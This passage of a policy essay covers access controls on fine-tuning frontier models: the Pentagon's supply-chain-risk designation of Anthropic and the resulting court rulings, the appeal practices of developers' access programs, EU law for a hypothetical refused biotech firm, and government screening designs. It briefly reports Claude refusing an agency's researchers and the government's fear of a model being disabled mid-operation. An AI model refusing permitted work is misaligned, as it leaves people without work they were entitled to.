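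The Pentagon didn't want a supplier to limit what it could lawfully do. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers hadn't raised them and that no supplier would ever have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

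Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing a six-month transition for those that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

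Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the company wanted a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later explained that the claim about approving operations referred to a December meeting where Anthropic had said the department would have to call it for permission to make an exception to its limits.

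Anthropic replied that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. In court, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic had such access. The government's actions are also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. To use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth would have had to treat Claude as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

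The dispute soon affected Anthropic's other customers. More than 100 businesses asked the company what the measures meant for them. One partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration from Claude to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company brought two cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United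 States Department of War*.

The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| Law | Risk it covers | Ruling | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | California court, 27 August: designation unlawful | Permanently blocked |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product | D.C. Circuit, 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 | In force |

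Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government in public, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

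The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of anything Anthropic said. It also read § 4713 as not requiring malicious intent. The difference between the statutes explains why one designation could fail and the other survive, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin's account seems more convincing, because Michael's memo cited Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason for concluding the risk had grown.

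Thayer takes the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses of it. The Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by buying from another supplier, though it would also have had to stop contractors from building Claude into the systems they sold to it.

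Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Courts rarely grant such requests. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) nevertheless considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

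On 20 November, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said only that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for war or supply chain activities, or for the things Anthropic refused to allow.

### When a safeguard counts as a risk

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters for fine-tuning because it concerns how a developer trains its models. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. The government could therefore exclude a developer because of refusals it trained into a model for safety.

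The evidence for this was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be the CDC incident, which involved the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic had worked to resolve it.

In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the ruling could reach well beyond AI. The firm asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply chain risk. A court might distinguish that case because everyone would know about the contractor's refusal in advance, whereas a model could refuse unexpectedly in the middle of an operation.

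The Pentagon accepts some limits on its use of AI models. On 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on the department's classified network. It said the deal reflected its ban on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026). In July, OpenAI said its defence contracts also ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

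These limits sound much like the two that Anthropic wanted to keep. The difference may be the exact wording, who interprets it, or how the companies negotiated. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

A large government customer can evidently put pressure on a developer that an ordinary customer can't. If a bank dislikes Anthropic's usage policy, it can switch to another developer, but it can't order other companies to do the same. Anthropic had the resources to resist, and it still went public in November, valued at almost $2 trillion. A small developer that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in.

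RUSI suggests that shared standards for access would help developers resist government pressure, because they would no longer have to negotiate alone. But if the developers wrote those standards themselves and agreed to refuse certain customers or uses, they could breach competition rules on joint refusals. A standard set by law would avoid that problem, but the government pressing the developers might also write the law.

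## What a refused applicant can learn and contest

A small firm that a developer turns away usually can't find out why. By contrast, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company could sue and force the government to produce its internal records. OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed instructions for applying to use their restricted models, but they reveal little about individual refusals and don't publish how many applicants they refuse. EU law requires some online services to give reasons and handle complaints, but it barely applies when a developer refuses to let a company fine-tune a model.

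### How five programs treat applicants

OpenAI requires an identity check, called organization verification, for some models and products. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program, now called Daybreak, gives approved security professionals models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does much the same with Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a restricted family of models for biologists. Only Microsoft's GPT-5 invitations concern fine-tuning, but the other programs also show how developers handle applications.

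| Program and date of evidence | Published criteria | Reasons for a refusal | Time to decision | Appeal | Refusal figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organization verification, August 2026 | Documents listed, but not which organisations are eligible | Common reasons only | None stated | Only if the refusal notice offers one | None |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak), November 2026 | Plan, ID and account security for individuals; separate route for organisations | No details | None stated | Support can't override a refusal | None |
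| GPT-Rosalind, November 2026 | Who may apply, but little on how OpenAI chooses | None promised | None stated | Follow the notice or ask support | None |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program, December 2026 | Detailed, by tier | None promised | Two days, two weeks or no target, by tier | None listed; reapply after seven days | None |
| Microsoft GPT-5 fine-tuning, June 2026 | None | None promised | None stated | None listed | None |

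Anthropic's criteria are the most useful. Its middle tier is for companies that look for weaknesses in computer systems by breaking into them with the owner's permission. Such a company can support its application with one piece of independent evidence, such as a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued software flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence can instead show that it registered at least a year ago, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Meeting these criteria does not guarantee approval, but a small firm can see what it lacks and work to obtain it.

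If Anthropic then refuses the firm, the firm learns much less. In October, Anthropic listed five factors that might explain why an organisation didn't have access. They included the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access, and whether it mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By December, Anthropic's description of the program no longer included the list. Anthropic didn't promise in either version to tell applicants which factor had counted against them. A refused firm can apply again with stronger evidence, but it has to guess which evidence was too weak.

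Anthropic does at least publish targets for how quickly it decides on applications. According to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the target was two business days in July and seven in October. By December it was two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one, though high demand was causing longer waits. Anthropic set no target for the highest tier, where it reviews every application with the US government.

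OpenAI lists common reasons why organization verification fails. Most are problems an applicant can fix, such as a blurry ID. But an applicant may also fail because it "does not meet current eligibility requirements", a reason that doesn't help it decide what to change.

GPT-Rosalind has become easier to apply for. At launch, OpenAI offered it only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, including Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Now organisations with an ordinary Business agreement and laboratories at American universities can also request it, and applicants can track their requests online. Another OpenAI program for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, still works more like Microsoft's invitations. It is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements,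 and they apply through their account representative.

Approved customers get better treatment than refused ones. In an approval email that a customer posted online, Anthropic (2026) offered members of its cyber program a form for reporting requests its safeguards wrongly blocked, and promised that staff would review each case. Anthropic could offer a similar form to applicants who think it wrongly refused them.

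### How complaints ended

*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes how OpenAI rejected a security researcher's application even though the researcher had passed the identity check run by its contractor, Persona. The rejection message said that either OpenAI couldn't verify the researcher's identity or the account was ineligible. Anthropic had immediately approved the same researcher for its cyber program. OpenAI also approved a colleague on the same team after a few attempts on different devices.

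An OpenAI staff member replied that the program allowed no retries or appeals and that the company couldn't explain the result. The researcher pointed out that OpenAI's website was inviting them to retry. Staff then moved the conversation to a private support ticket, but the problem was still unresolved when the researcher last posted. The researcher suspected that the cause was an earlier application they had mistakenly submitted through the form for organisations.

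Another user, ryanlldridge, did know why the organisation was refused. It had submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID. Staff confirmed this and explained that an organisation can lose the right to try again after a rejection, so an easily corrected mistake shut this one out.

Staff have sometimes been more helpful. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a staff member offered to look into the accounts of users who were still stuck. Another user in the thread was advised to use a different ID or wait 90 days. Waiting probably wouldn't work under OpenAI's current rules, which are stricter.

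After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals' access to the lower Daybreak tier and apologised for the error. It asked them to apply again under its current requirements but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

These accounts come mostly from frustrated customers, and OpenAI may have had a good reason to refuse some of them. But the security researcher couldn't tell a justified refusal from a software fault, and the support staff apparently couldn't either. A company that doesn't let anyone question its refusals will have more trouble finding such faults.

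### What EU law gives a refused firm

Suppose Linden, a five-person biotech firm in Belgium, is developing gene therapies that use a harmless virus to carry genes into patients' cells. It has laboratory results for 6,000 altered versions of the virus's shell. It applies to fine-tune a strong closed model on these results to predict which new shells are worth making. The developer replies that Linden isn't eligible.

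The closest thing to a right of appeal is in the European Union's platform-to-business regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150*, which protects businesses that depend on app stores, online marketplaces and similar services to reach consumers. A platform that suspends such a business must give written reasons, based on grounds in its published terms, and let the business clarify the facts. If the suspension was a mistake, the platform should restore access without undue delay. Platforms must also have an internal system for handling complaints, according to the legal database IRIS Merlin.

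The regulation doesn't help Linden, because the developer isn't connecting it with consumers. The regulation excludes services that only connect businesses with each other, and Linden isn't using the developer to find customers of any kind. If Linden sold an app in a store that the developer ran, the regulation would probably cover the store, but not the fine-tuning service. Linden would also have trouble because it was never a customer. *Article 4 Restriction, suspension and termination* requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts or suspends service to "a given business user", which suggests someone it already serves.

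Even this protection may soon disappear. The European Commission has proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Göhsl's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that repeal is complicated because the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, relies on some of the regulation's definitions. On 21 October, member states agreed a negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their version would repeal parts of the regulation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

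The regulation stays in force until a new law changes it. In October, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament agreed its own position. *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an entry in the legislation tracker BILL, lists the talks as already under way and says that provisions other laws refer to could remain in force until the end of 2032. BILL warns that its AI-generated text may contain errors.

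The Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, might have helped Linden if the developer had accepted it and later shut it out, but Linden never got far enough to upload anything. The Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account because of illegal content or content that breaks their terms, and a cloud service that stores customers' files can count as a hosting service. A developer that stored Linden's laboratory results and then suspended its account because of them might therefore owe Linden an explanation. The Act's right to an internal complaint is narrower, because it applies only to platforms that spread users' content to the public, which a private fine-tuning service doesn't do.

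Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Linden can't use this right because it is a company, and the GDPR protects only individuals.

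A self-employed researcher who failed an automatic identity check would have a better case. They would have to show that software alone made the decision and that losing access affected them significantly. The significant effect would be easier to show for someone who depended on the model for their living than for a hobbyist. If they succeeded, OpenAI could hardly defend its rule that nobody can manually override a verification result. The Digital Omnibus would amend Article 22 too, but a draft report in Parliament largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

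None of the three laws therefore entitles Linden to a reason for the refusal or a hearing. Competition law might, but only if the developer were dominant and Linden could afford a case that would probably last longer than the model stayed in use.

### A workable appeal procedure

A developer could set up an appeal procedure without waiting for a new law, and most of the parts already exist. Anthropic publishes detailed criteria and decision targets. The platform-to-business regulation provides a model for giving written reasons and handling complaints. An independent board like the one Bucknall and Trager proposed for research access could hear appeals.

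Linden would first need to know the criteria. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a form for organisations that want to use its standard models for biology, suggests what they might include. Applicants must prove their identity and describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The terms also mention separating the duties of staff with privileged access and naming someone to watch for insider threats. A pharmaceutical company can do this easily, but Linden has only five employees. The criteria should therefore offer small firms an equivalent, as Anthropic's do. For example, Linden could have an outside biosafety officer review its use of the model every month.

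The developer would then have ten working days to decide, about as long as Anthropic's target for its middle tier. If the developer refused, it would have to say which criteria Linden had failed and what evidence could change the decision. Suppose it gives two reasons: Linden hasn't shown that anyone independent oversees its laboratory safety, and training on virus shells could teach the model something dangerous.

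Linden can answer the first point immediately. It rents space in a university building, where the university's biosafety committee inspects all the work, but the application form had no question about that. On the second point, it offers to let the developer remove any data that could apply to dangerous viruses and test the finished model.

A reviewer outside both the sales and safety teams would have 20 working days to consider this answer. The sales team has a reason to favour a customer with a large contract over Linden. The safety team would be defending its own decision, and people will blame it if Linden misuses the model but probably won't notice if a therapy arrives two years late. The reviewer should be able to consult both teams but shouldn't report to either, and the developer shouldn't be able to dismiss the reviewer for admitting or refusing too many applicants.

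The reviewer asks an outside virologist to look at Linden's data and then approves part of the request. Linden may use supervised fine-tuning on the 6,000 results, and the developer will test the model before Linden can use it. But the reviewer turns down reinforcement fine-tuning with a grader on Linden's own server, because the developer couldn't see what the grader rewarded. Linden knows why that part was refused, and it could upload the grader for inspection and ask again.

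Appeals would also let in some attackers by mistake. In the earlier invented example, a screen refused 9,990 legitimate applicants and 80 malicious ones. If they all appealed, and the reviewer admitted 60% of the legitimate applicants and 10% of the malicious ones, 5,994 legitimate customers and eight attackers would get in. If we ignore the cost of the reviews, the appeals would be worthwhile as long as the harm from one attacker was less than about 750 times the loss from one wrongful refusal. The screen itself made sense only if the harm was more than about 125 times that loss, so a developer should have both when the ratio is between those two figures. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the ratio could be far higher, and the reviewer would need to be much stricter.

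Finally, the developer would publish yearly figures on applications, refusals, appeals and successful appeals, by size and type of applicant. If it refused 120 of 400 firms with fewer than 50 employees (30%) but only 20 of 400 larger ones (5%), the gap wouldn't prove that it was unfair, because small firms might have weaker security. But if 40 of the refused small firms appealed and 24 succeeded, the original decisions would look unreliable. Publishing the main reasons for refusal would help show whether the problem was security, missing documents or something else. The developer could combine very small categories so that nobody could identify Linden as the only Belgian gene therapy firm in the table.

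### Giving reasons without exposing secrets

Explaining refusals could teach attackers how to pass, but the risk depends on what the developer reveals. An attacker who reads Anthropic's criteria still has to find two certified testers and wait until their company has been registered for a year. If a developer revealed that it rejected training files in which more than 2% of the examples mentioned a particular toxin, the attacker could easily stay at 1%. Developers should therefore publish requirements that are hard to fake and keep their detection rules secret.

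American lending law makes a similar compromise. Lenders generally have to tell refused applicants the main reasons, or how to request them, but they don't have to explain how each factor affected the result. A developer could likewise tell Linden that its evidence of laboratory oversight was too weak, without disclosing how it scored the application. Someone could still learn about the checks by applying repeatedly and comparing the answers, so the developer might allow each verified organisation only one appeal every six months.

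Secret intelligence is harder to handle. Suppose an intelligence agency had warned the developer that one of Linden's investors was connected to a foreign weapons program. Telling Linden might expose the agency's source. The developer could tell Linden only that it had a security concern it couldn't describe, and send the file to a reviewer with security clearance. In British courts, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates already challenge secret evidence on behalf of people who aren't allowed to see it. A special advocate could ask whether the agency had confused Linden's investor with someone of the same name.

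This is still much weaker than a normal hearing. The investor may have sold its shares a year ago, but Linden can't say so if it doesn't know that the investor is the problem. The reviewer could ask Linden for its full shareholder history, along with enough other questions to hide which answer matters. That won't work if the developer knows only that officials objected to a name. In that case, only a public authority with access to the intelligence could review the refusal properly.

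### What an appeal can't fix

An appeal can correct a mistaken refusal only if the developer sells the service. After January, no reviewer at OpenAI could restore public fine-tuning of GPT-4.1. If the developer had computing capacity for only 50 customers, admitting Linden would mean turning away someone else who might have just as good a case.

The yearly figures would also leave out firms that never apply. Public criteria would encourage some of them to apply, but a refusal rate would still understate how many firms the tier excludes.

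The reviewer can also be wrong. An honest applicant and a skilful liar may submit the same documents, and Linden's 6,000 results can't prove what its staff will do next year. Someone still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, even if the reviewer is independent of the sales team.

A voluntary procedure also lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. OpenAI's terms for biology research let it suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. A developer with such a clause could reject a reviewer's decision, or abolish the reviewer's job after a few rulings it disliked, and Linden would have no legal right to stop it.

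## Moving the decision to governments or standards bodies

Because a developer can abolish its own appeal procedure at any time, some critics want a public body to decide who gets access, or at least to write the rules. The US government did something similar in June 2026, when it helped choose the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Those customers could use the model but not fine-tune it, but officials could approve customers for fine-tuning in the same way, so the episode shows some benefits and risks of government screening.

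### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework. The test would measure AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models cross it. Under the framework, developers would give the government early access to covered models and work with it to select the "trusted partners" who get them next.

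Under the order, the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners do. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted-partner stage can last, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or the period that proved negotiable. The cut from 90 days suggests that negotiation played a large part.

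The order says that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, and that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. A company that officials kept off a list of trusted partners therefore couldn't sue under the order, though it might have a claim under another law.

The order doesn't mention fine-tuning, and its test would be a poor basis for deciding who may do it. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses could fall below its threshold. It also measures only the developer's original model, not the versions customers would train.

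### About 20 approved customers

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, before the government had finished the framework. The government had approved each of the roughly 20 companies that took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected officials to approve customers one by one.

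Accounts differ on how much power the officials had. OpenAI said publicly only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", and Fortune described a process of sharing names and receiving feedback. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The memo is probably more accurate, since OpenAI had less reason to play down the government's role to employees, and it matches what Axios reported.

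None of these accounts explains what would have made officials reject a proposed customer. OpenAI didn't identify the customers either, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had simply proposed its largest clients.

According to DW, officials worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find weaknesses in software. In OpenAI's tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 found bugs and some building blocks for an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI judged the model to be below its "Critical" threshold and acknowledged that tests can't cover every way people might use it. These findings could justify a short delay, but they give no reason to think these 20 companies were safer than the ones that had to wait.

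OpenAI accepted the restriction but said it shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers and people defending computer systems. It called the preview the surest route to a wider release, which came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### What happened to the framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official told reporters only that the White House would discuss it with industry that week (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

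In September the framework was still confidential. The government and the developers don't have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

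GPT-5.6 had a government-approved customer list, but no later release is known to have had one. OpenAI submitted its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, for review, and Altman said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it." NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports his remarks but doesn't mention an approved list. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it limited the model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and gave the government early access. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* doesn't suggest that officials picked the group.

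This is weak evidence that the practice stopped, because nobody has to disclose it. The trusted-partner program still attracts interest. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Anthropic also reviews every application to the highest tier of its cyber program with the government. But the July headline of *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), which said the White House and not the developers now decided who gets access to frontier models, claims more than the later releases support.

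### Three designs for fine-tuning

A government could control fine-tuning more openly than this by licensing customers or their projects itself. Alternatively, a standards body could write criteria for developers to apply, or independent auditors could check the decisions developers make under their own rules. Linden, the five-person Belgian biotech firm that wants to fine-tune a model on its virus shells, would fare differently under each arrangement.

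| Design | Who decides | Who can appeal | Cost to a small applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator licenses customers or uses | Officials | The applicant, to a tribunal or court | High for each licence, but one licence could satisfy every developer |
| A standards body writes criteria | The developer, using shared criteria | The applicant, if the standard requires an appeal procedure | Moderate, and the applicant can reuse its evidence |
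| Auditors check developers' decisions | The developer, using its own criteria | Nobody directly, unless the auditor can reopen cases | Almost nothing beyond the developer's own application |
| GPT-5.6 preview, for comparison | OpenAI and officials | Nobody, as far as is known | No public way to apply |

Under the first design, it matters a lot whether the regulator licenses customers or uses. Suppose a thorough application costs Linden $15,000 in staff time and legal advice. Applying separately to four developers would cost $60,000, so a single customer licence that all four accepted would save it money even at $40,000. But if Linden needed a new licence at that price for each project, three projects a year would cost $120,000, which might be more than it pays one of its scientists. These prices are invented, but a large pharmaceutical company could easily pay any of them.

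Licensing customers takes less work than licensing each use, but like an identity check, it doesn't show what the customer will train the model to do. Licensing each use would solve that problem but require many more reviews. OpenAI's customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024. If an official spent four hours on each of 200,000 jobs, the regulator would need about 440 full-time staff just to read the applications. The regulator would do better to approve harmless categories such as insurance claims in advance, and to examine individual projects only when they involve both the strongest models and dangerous subjects. Linden's virus shells would probably still need an individual licence.

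The second design leaves the decision with the developer but stops it from setting its own criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes something close to this for the executive order's trusted partners. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, would publish criteria for who qualifies, based on applicants' functions. Research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the government's assessments of models. Officials would still make the final decisions.

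The Federation's proposal is about early access to use a model, so its criteria would need changes to work for fine-tuning. Criteria based on function could help a small water company whose work protects the public. But Linden doesn't run any infrastructure, so the criteria for it would need to cover its training data, the security of its account and the people who oversee its laboratory.

A standard would also have to define what approval allows. RUSI points out that "trusted partner" isn't an access level and can be read as a political designation. It recommends borrowing principles from computer security, including giving people no more access than they need and setting an end date. For Linden, this might mean six months of supervised fine-tuning on one model, using only the data it had declared. If Linden later wanted reinforcement fine-tuning, it would have to apply again, but it could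 reuse most of its evidence.

Auditing would cost Linden the least and help it the least. Suppose a developer refuses 1,000 applicants a year, 100 of them wrongly, and an auditor examines 50 refusals chosen at random. If the auditor can recognise a wrongful refusal, the chance of finding at least one is about 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). But on average the auditor would examine only 5 of the 100 wrongful refusals, so Linden's would probably go unexamined.

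An auditor could still do things that an individual appeal can't. For example, it could check whether the developer refused small firms more often than large firms with similar security and plans. Linden would never see enough files to prove that. To do this, the auditor needs access to approvals as well as refusals, and it needs income that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer.

### What existing rules cover

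The European Union's AI Act deals with fine-tuning mainly by setting duties for the companies that do it. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of a model provider only if its training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Linden would need a tiny fraction of that to train on 6,000 laboratory results. The rule spares Linden a lot of paperwork but doesn't give it a right to fine-tune anyone's model.

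The Act also lets the EU's AI Office demand information from developers and evaluate their models, with help from independent experts. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the US order. But the powers are for examining models, and a customer who is refused access can't use them.

Two Californian bills from 2025 resemble parts of the second and third designs. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI developers or their models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. Both bills concern who checks developers, and a certifying body or registered auditor could review how a developer chooses its fine-tuning customers if its task included this.

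The White House accord of 29 September 2026 already commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits and enforce repairs. As summarized in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, all four layers concern how models behave rather than which customers get access. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

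In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The companies could also have the auditors review customer admissions at little extra cost, because the auditors will already be inside the company and checking a sample of 50 refusals is a small job compared with testing whether a frontier model might hack something. But the developers would be paying the auditors, so the Federation's research centres would be more independent. Their contracts limit outside work, and they don't rely on money from developers.

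### Whether public bodies would choose better

The main argument for a public body is that people can hold it to account. Tech Policy Press compares the executive order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes criteria, asks for comments or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. A licence for fine-tuning could work the same way. If the regulator refused Linden a licence, it would have to give reasons, and a court could overturn a decision that ignored the evidence.

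In the GPT-5.6 preview, an excluded company faced two unexplained judgements, OpenAI's and the government's, instead of the usual one. The preview is therefore good evidence that involving a government doesn't by itself make access decisions accountable. It is much weaker evidence about a regulator working under a statute, because the officials who approved the 20 companies had neither a finished framework nor a legal duty to explain their decisions.

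A government can also aim for equal treatment where a developer has no commercial reason to. The June order directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer that sells $10 million contracts is unlikely to seek out such customers. But the order concerns defenders of important systems, and the preview reached only a few companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes those companies as American, so the government may have added a test of nationality to whatever tests OpenAI was using.

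Political favour is the most serious danger. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that involving officials in choosing partners could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. His concern is plausible, since a federal judge found in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Nobody has shown that officials kept a company off the GPT-5.6 list for political reasons, but this would be very hard to show because the names are secret and the criteria are unpublished.

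Calling the framework voluntary doesn't offer much protection against this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, from the other side of American politics, had reached a similar conclusion by the day the preview began. OpenAI describes its cooperation as voluntary, and formally it was. But two weeks earlier the government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, so developers knew what it could do if they refused a request. The order's promise not to require licences doesn't rule out such action, because it covers only the order's own section on frontier models.

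The delay was modest, as GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after the preview started. This suggests that officials can handle a few dozen decisions quickly when a large company is pressing them. Linden couldn't apply that kind of pressure, and a licensing office with thousands of applications would be slower. A six-month wait for a licence would use up a third of the 18 months that Microsoft's invited customers can expect to have for fine-tuning GPT-5. A standards body can take years to agree on a text. RUSI suggests publishing basic criteria first and the formal standard later. That seems right for fine-tuning too, since even a rough list of requirements would help Linden more than the word "ineligible".

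Large firms could also shape the rules to suit themselves. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the White House framework. Big companies that know what reviewers want can prepare earlier and more cheaply than smaller competitors that don't. According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competition.

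The current arrangement already favours large customers. Its $10 million minimum shuts Linden out, as would a captured standard that required a full-time security officer. The standard would at least be public, so Linden could argue that a part-time officer would be enough. Capture would leave Linden worse off than it is now if large developers persuaded a regulator to require licences for models that Linden can currently train without permission.

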